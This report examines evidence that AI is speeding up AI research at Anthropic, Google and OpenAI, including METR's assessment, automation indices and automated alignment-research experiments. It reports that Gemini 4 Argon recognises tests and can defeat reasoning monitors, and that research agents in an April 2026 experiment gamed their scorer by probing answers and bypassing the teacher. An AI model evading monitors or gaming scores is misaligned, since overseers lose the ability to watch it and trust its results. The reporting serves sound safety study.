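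The entry-level threshold is easier to picture, but it is a weak indicator of research speed. A model might fail to replace a junior researcher because it doesn't retain decisions made last month, yet still help every senior researcher finish twice as many experiments. A model could also replace junior researchers without speeding up research much, if the company's progress was limited mainly by computing power or good ideas.

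Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The policy relies instead on regular Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are. For AI R&D, Anthropic has since focused on whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This measure includes the combined effect of all the company's models and staff, which no test of a single model can capture. But like OpenAI's lagging indicator, it provides a late warning, and using it also requires working out how much of the change is due to AI.

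### From tests to staff surveys

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, all of the company's AI R&D tests were close to saturation. Heavy users of the model reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. The mean was higher because a few people gave very large estimates.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the tests had saturated and the conclusion rested on a survey of 16 employees, so one changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points. Anthropic also drew on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but did not publish the data. METR decided that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey questions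 were not detailed enough.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. For example, Claude now makes the code in Anthropic's training-code task run 52 times faster, so the task can no longer show that Claude is too weak to be a concern.

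In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but concluded that the work was not yet going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

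The next estimates came from the system cards for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, which gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 followed in November. It is higher than Haiku's because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae explains, so much of the apparent rapid rise in those weeks came from better data. Still, all three figures are well above what some informed outsiders had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

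### Code and productivity inside Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which included some of the internal data behind its view that AI was speeding up its work. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, since some of the remaining lines were generated automatically, not written by people.

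The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code went into work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes did not save four years of research.

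Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that even so, the eightfold figure implies a large gain. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and finds that every standard economic model he tried puts the gain in researchers' effective output from coding agents alone at more than 2 times. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose that research output depends on code and on all other work as follows:

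research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If half of the new code is padding or has little value, useful code has grown only fourfold and output grows by a factor of about 1.6. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on code quality. Anthropic's staff disagree about this, though many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

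Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Limiting the estimate to those projects improves on counting code, because it excludes work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

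Later estimates are even higher. The Indian Express reports that the twelvefold gain in the October polls was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers using early 2026 tools, in which the median estimated gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's employees should give higher estimates because they have better models and more practice, and because they answered a different question, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by better tools alone.

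Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested the settings one at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. As in OpenAI's records, a model judges whether each session succeeded, and changes in the kind of work people give Claude can affect the rate.

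### Claude's choice of the next step

Most of this evidence is about carrying out work that a person has chosen. Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude can choose the next step well. It searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It then showed Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

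Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice in 51% of these cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 64%. The difference is good evidence that Mythos Preview makes better choices than Opus 4.5, because both models faced the same cases. The results are much weaker evidence that either model makes better choices than humans, because Anthropic selected cases in which the human had erred, and almost any sensible alternative to a bad decision has a fair chance of looking better.

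Anthropic checked this by repeating the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If q is the share of decisions in which researchers go wrong, the share in which Claude would do better is roughly

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is above 0.68, so Claude's choice would usually be the better one only if researchers took a wrong turn in more than two-thirds of their decisions. This is a rough guide, because real sessions contain many ordinary decisions in neither group. But it suggests that in spring 2026 Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher's judgement. A second opinion could still save a lot of time if the researcher could recognise the good suggestions.

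Anthropic argues that research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never acquires good judgement. New ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this work, so each researcher can direct much more of it. This argument is sound but incomplete, because directing more work also means making more decisions. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing between them has become more important.

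### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development is automated, and to what degree. The main figure is the share of work at automation level 4 (AL4), where Claude leads and a person supervises, as with a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The index improves on the share of code because it covers research as well as programming and accounts for who leads the work. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings. A Claude model might overrate another Claude model's work, or mistake a detailed plan for leadership when a researcher had already settled the important questions in a short conversation. If a newer model rated the August work, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Researchers could check for both problems by rating a sample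 of the February and August work themselves, without knowing which month it came from.

Even if the 26% figure is exactly right, it would account for only part of a doubling in research speed. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of any larger speed-up must come from work that people still lead with Claude's help. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI accelerated research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

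Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends the trend and calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research might be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. The two published figures alone allow very different forecasts. If the starting value was 1%, a straight line through them reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches half in October 2026. The shadow evaluations also suggest that the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate.

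### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, spending on agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with the two people they believed knew most about measuring acceleration at Anthropic. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

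METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that the redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

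The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The newer rate is about 29 points a year, so a 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier rate of about 15. The newer trend includes three models that Anthropic trained between July and October and had not released when METR wrote. Outside measurements of acceleration can lag because a laboratory's best models may already be speeding up its research while the public index contains only their predecessors.

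METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely because it expected diminishing returns from extra research effort, and because progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers can't produce by themselves. After seeing the internal data, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The group's change of mind is some evidence that the redacted material is persuasive, but readers can't check whether it should have persuaded them.

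The investigators also looked for anything likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, including shortages of data, compute for training and experiments, and new algorithmic ideas. They saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but they were not confident in this conclusion, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

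### Whether 1.9 times is enough

METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. What this implies for a threshold of 2 depends on how one reads the percentage. Read most literally, it means that 80% of the added speed comes from AI. The pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, so AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and on its own would have raised the pace to 1.72.

One could instead compare the present pace with what it would be without AI. The other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, so the present pace of 1.9 is 1.61 times as fast. This comparison may be closer to what matters for safety, since it measures the difference AI makes today. If the causes multiply rather than add, 80% could also mean AI's share of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and AI's contribution would be 1.9^0.8, or 1.67.

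The table applies the three readings to METR's central estimate and to both ends of its 95% confidence interval. The last row gives the total acceleration at which AI's part would reach 2.

| Total acceleration | Old pace plus AI's addition | Pace with AI compared with pace without it | AI's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
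| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.28 |
| Needed for AI's part to reach 2 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 2.38 |

On the central estimate, AI had not doubled the pace of progress under any of the three readings. The total acceleration is below 2, so this would hold even if AI had caused all of it. At the top of the interval, AI had more than doubled the pace under all three. The 80% figure is also very uncertain, so the true range is wider than the table shows.

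Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless wrote, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that from her reading of her colleagues' report and the RSP, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." The choice of baseline may explain the difference. Anthropic's original definition compared progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, and with the most capable model in the world. METR compared Anthropic's models with their own progress from 2024 to 2025. If the correct baseline were 15% slower than the one METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 would become 2.2. Cotra may also give less weight to the requirement that AI cause the acceleration.

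METR found that AI's contribution had grown over the year and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's average effect since October 2025 is smaller than its effect in October 2026. If a company takes "sustained" to mean a full year of clearly AI-driven doubling, it could cross the threshold months before it says so. Because METR's confidence interval is so wide, it would be more cautious to prepare the safeguards for the threshold now than to wait for an estimate clearly above 2.

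### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but companies also use chips to test ideas before a large training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments too. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

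software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stays the same, making software progress 1.9 times as fast takes 3.2 times as much research labour. If labour and compute increase together, 1.9 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Anthropic might not have bought those chips if its researchers had been less productive, so whether to credit AI with the chips' effect is partly a matter of definition. The distinction matters for forecasts because AI labour can multiply as fast as models improve, while adding chips requires factories, electricity and money. If much of the acceleration depends on R&D compute, it can't continue without a growing supply of chips.

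Greenblatt's equation is also a useful check on the staff polls. If R&D compute stays the same, a fourfold increase in effective labour would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, and a twelvefold increase would make it 3.9 times as fast. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's estimate, which covers all progress in capability, only some of which comes from software. Even so, an acceleration of about 2 fits the March estimate of 4 much better than the October estimate of 12.

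Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up to OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time benefit a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak at the time.

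This is a serious objection, because each company seems to have sped up once. If coding agents can double the pace of research, OpenAI's models should have accelerated a second time. But by OpenAI's figures, its agents ran for less than one workday per human workday until June 2026, so any effect on its released models could have come too late to appear in the trend. METR agrees that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. Catching up could explain much of the original change, while AI explains a growing part of the speed since then.

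If the cause was a one-time improvement in training, the index should continue to rise at a steady rate, or slow down once Anthropic has caught up. If AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI, the rate should keep rising. A year of data is too little to distinguish the two accounts reliably, particularly with so few models.

The measured acceleration also depends on the choice of trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's analysis rules out a jump with no change in the rate, but not this combination. If AI caused 80% of this smaller acceleration, it would have raised the pace to only 1.5 times the earlier rate. A jump from building a larger model can't recur every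 few months, so including it in the trend may overstate the pace of future progress.

### METR's independence and the stock-market listing

Anthropic invited METR to investigate, and the report appeared in the month Anthropic planned to go public. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the listing could be the largest ever. Evidence that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before could attract investors, even if it worries others. Anthropic also decided which evidence the public could see.

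METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. According to its *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on AI companies for access to their data and free use of their models. A company might not invite back an evaluator that embarrassed it, and no law obliged Anthropic to give METR access.

METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence, since in May it publicly rejected the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its finding that the August report understated the acceleration is weaker evidence, because that correction could also please investors. The timing is probably less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep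 accelerating.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised that the company would report within weeks on how fast it was progressing and where it stood under the RSP. A useful report would state the baseline, the estimated share due to AI and the result that would count as a doubling. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation with each new model, even if Anthropic kept its training methods secret.

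## Google: research thresholds and AI-assisted model development

Google has a threshold similar to Anthropic's, based on whether AI has sped up AI progress, but Google's does not specify a number. In October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration from its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. That month its co-founder Sergey Brin described Google as starting on recursive self-improvement.

### The acceleration and automation levels

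Google DeepMind has had a safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, since May 2024. Version 3.1 (2026) has two critical capability levels for machine-learning R&D. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions.

A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost as the team.

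Faster progress and the replacement of research teams can happen separately. If agents help every researcher finish experiments twice as fast, progress may accelerate even though every team is still needed. A model could also replace a team at the same cost and speed, and the pace of progress would stay the same until Google ran more copies.

Google treats automation as more dangerous than acceleration, because anyone who stole a model that could automate AI research and had enough computing power could soon build much stronger models. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's way of working, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. Google therefore recommends security level 4 for automation and level 3 for acceleration, on a scale aligned with one from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 may include measures to prevent anyone acting alone from accessing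 the model's weights, and level 4 may add isolating the weights and securing data centres more tightly.

Both definitions leave a lot to interpretation. "Any team" could mean every research team at Google or just one, and a model that took over a small group's kernel work would qualify only under the second reading. The acceleration level has no number for "substantially" and no period for "historical rates", whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic looks for a doubling. If progress at Google sped up by half, its managers could defend saying either that the model had reached the level or that it hadn't. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the policy more broadly for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

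Like OpenAI's lagging indicator, the acceleration level measures what has already happened. A test before release can only suggest that a model is strong enough to speed up AI progress.

### Early-warning tests and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google now sets an alert threshold for each critical level to flag models that might reach it before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results and expert opinion. A model that crosses it isn't necessarily dangerous, but Google must then study how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response.

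If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google's response can include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test is easier than expected, but a company that kept raising the threshold whenever a model crossed it would never get a warning. Outsiders could judge each change if Google published both thresholds and its reason for the change.

The timing of Google's assessments is a weakness for this kind of risk. Google requires a full assessment before a model's first external release and lighter checks after post-training. A model can therefore help build its successor before the model itself has been fully assessed, unless a lighter check prompts Google to act sooner. Once a model reaches a critical research level, Google DeepMind also requires a review before high-risk internal uses, but not before further development.

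Google has to test cautiously for weapons risks, because outsiders might work harder than its testers to get a model to help with an attack. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it also uses records of its own progress to judge how close a model is to the research thresholds. This is a good argument, because a company should be able to tell if its models have greatly sped up its research, and it means that the best evidence is in the company's own files.

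In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks. The tracked level for research and misalignment is about stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. Google has no tracked level for a smaller speed-up in research.

### Findings for the Gemini models

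In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, but its average RE-Bench score of 1.27 was already higher than the score of METR's reference solutions, so Google needed other evidence for later models.

Google carried out a "holistic assessment" of research risks for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, but it found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved.

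The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures behind these findings in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and rated the risk of AI speeding up AI research as low for now. Argon solved only about half of the problems in an internal test. People still had to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training had gone wrong.

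Senior staff can see whether whole projects are moving faster, which a task test can't show. But with 12 respondents, one changed answer moves a result by eight percentage points. Senior staff may also use agents less than the researchers who report to them, and they could misjudge the effect of AI, as the developers in METR's randomised trial did.

Google couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. Neither research level is on this list, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He warns that holistic assessments work only if the company has a strong safety culture, and fail completely if its leaders merely want to look safe. So far he has found the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable.

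The stealth finding also matters for research, because sabotage of a successor's training is harder to catch if the agent can evade oversight. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models and, when it has a motive, can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning. However, evading these monitors makes it worse at hard tasks, which limits how useful evasion would be in difficult research. Google monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and avoids training models directly against those monitors so that the models' reasoning stays informative.

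### AlphaEvolve and savings in training

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how Gemini models can speed up Gemini's own training. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may change and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from a database and prompts Gemini models to improve them. It runs and scores each new version, keeps promising ones and repeats the process. A smaller, faster Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.

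AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. Google reported that this made one of Gemini's training kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, and its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

The gap between 23% and 1% is another case of Amdahl's law. If the kernel ran 1.23 times as fast, it must have taken up about 5% of the training time:

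0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01

Saving 1% of a large training run is worth a lot of money, but Google would need about 69 successive 1% savings to halve the training time. The result is recursive only in a weak sense. Gemini made Gemini's training cheaper, but a model that costs less to train isn't automatically better at finding the next saving. People also still had to choose the problem and write the scoring program.

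Google has since used Argon for similar engineering work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon agents freed more than 300 TiB of memory across Google's data centres. They also replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder, making it 2.7 times as fast as an earlier version in the same language. These savings are useful, but most of the work is ordinary software engineering. Agents are also rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel. As at Anthropic, they can produce code faster than the company can safely approve it, and the kernel code is still going through audits and tests before Google can use it.

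### How much code needs little human work

Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now considers that number "meaningless" because AI deeply influences all the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He also said that rollbacks, in which engineers restore an older version of a program after finding a fault, fell by a third. This suggests that quality has not suffered, although better testing before release could also reduce rollbacks.

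A more useful figure is the share of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that people delegate entirely to an agent. At Google DeepMind, this share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, iXBT reports. The remaining 88% or so still needed human editing, although AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. People also review every change before release, so even fully delegated changes take some human time.

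If the delegated changes took no human time and everything else stayed the same, coding would go only 1.14 times as fast (1/0.881). The real gain could be larger, because agents also speed up the changes that people edit. It could be smaller if people mostly delegate trivial fixes, since a one-line fix and a new training method each count as one change.

The share is growing, but two figures are too few to reliably predict how fast it will keep growing. With linear growth, it would reach half of all changes in spring 2030. With growth at a constant percentage rate, it would do so around the start of 2028.

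### Brin's treadmill and Pichai's end state

Brin made his remark at a roundtable about Argon, which Business Insider reported on October 15, according to IT之家's *谷歌布林重磅发声*. He said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working together on the next version. He pointed to the Flash models that Google had released before Argon.

Later that month, Pichai told the Big Technology Podcast, "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI." According to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said agents already help researchers with various parts of model development, in loops that include people. He expected this collaboration to develop further into 2027.

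The two men's remarks don't contradict each other because they describe different stages. Brin described AI-assisted development, which fits Google's finding that people remain involved. This falls well short of Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires full autonomy. The term is also ambiguous in a forecast from Gladstone AI, which interviewed researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. Most of those researchers expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, but by Brin's loose usage it was already beginning.

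Google is pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI). Hindustan Times relays a report that Brin has pushed to direct resources towards it, and Google DeepMind has a head of RSI and AI for science, Vihan Jain. Jain sees a sign of progress in a post-training team asking for an allowance of Argon use instead of more chips. Such a request would show that the team finds Argon valuable, but not that the next model will arrive sooner.

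Google released Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Argon widely available. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented this as a sign of the company's pace in a statement published in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. The interval reflects launch dates more than research speed, because Google had announced Argon on September 30 but initially restricted access to it, and Brin had said that the company would be a couple of models ahead by the time his roundtable video appeared.

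### Google's closest figure to a measured acceleration

Google has not published a figure showing that its acceleration threshold has been reached. The closest is an internal index of Gemini's progress, which combines 92 tests. According to iXBT, the index has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The new rate is about 1.3 times the old one, well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, and the change is not statistically significant.

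Progress may have accelerated even though Google's result wasn't significant. Google had only about half a year of data after April 1, and few models can have come out in that time. If Google's uncertainty were proportionally about as large as METR's was for Anthropic, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 1.9. The data would then be consistent with no acceleration or with one as large as METR's central estimate for Anthropic. This comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests and baseline periods.

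Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the research. The threshold is met only if using the model caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's point about Anthropic also applies to Google, since a company may give its researchers more chips because AI has made them more productive.

Pichai's remarks offer some support for Google's explanation. He told Big Technology that Google's current computing power reflects decisions he made in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to justify buying chips for them to do research. But he also said Google was giving up short-term cloud revenue to leave more computing power for frontier AI. That is a current decision, and more productive researchers could be one reason for it.

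More data would make the ratio less uncertain, but Google would still have to decide whether a lasting 1.3-fold or 1.9-fold acceleration counts as "substantially" faster.

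## Automated alignment research: the same ability as a safety goal

One reason AI companies give for building automated researchers is that these systems could do safety research. Alignment work involves a lot of writing code, training models and running experiments, much like the work in MLE-bench and PostTrainBench. An agent that can train a model to score higher in mathematics may also be able to train it to lie less.

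### The argument and its premises

OpenAI made this argument in July 2023, when it set up a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that people can't reliably supervise such systems, so training methods that depend on human judgement would stop working. OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that OpenAI would then ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence, so people would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves.

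OpenAI now plans to build a general AI researcher by March 2028, not an alignment specialist. In September 2026 it wrote that this system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and gave this as part of its reason for building it. Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important for safety research to keep pace. Both arguments support using agents for safety once they exist, but only OpenAI's is also a reason to build them.

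Both arguments assume that skill at improving AI carries over to making it safe. They also assume that people can check the results, since a wrong answer about safety that everyone believes may be worse than no answer. Finally, the company has to spend enough of the agents' time on safety. If agents multiply all research labour by ten and 5% of it still goes to safety, safety research will grow tenfold, but so will the capabilities research that makes it necessary.

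In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

### The weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026

Leike later worked on an early test of the idea at Anthropic, described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 researched weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It models the situation of people supervising a future system smarter than they are.

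The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better, after learning from the teacher's often mistaken labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy with weak teacher − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time (invented figures). A PGR of 0.23 would then mean that a student trained by the teacher is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

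Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. In five more days, the agents recovered 97%, running for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

People had already chosen the problem, models, data and score, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had.

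The human baseline is fairly weak. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But an agent hour costs $22, and being able to run so many of them is much of the appeal of automation.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this let the agents tune their methods to the test. Some agents cheated outright. They changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and saw from the score which answer was right. On a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the teacher. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones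 after each fix.

The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Anthropic then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's announcement describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78, so Anthropic may not have tested the best method at that scale.

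The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, then corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own untrained preferences. On Anthropic's production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way to elicit them would help. The agents had found a method that worked on small models, but the safety argument depends on it working on large ones.

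### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten failures closer to ordinary safety training. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), leaking private information, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

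Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, even if the others improve greatly. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, because a model that refused to do anything could otherwise look safe.

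The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a held-out benchmark. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These results are much better evidence of transfer than the April experiment provided.

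#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people, unlike the agents, could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

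The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares average or best results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea.

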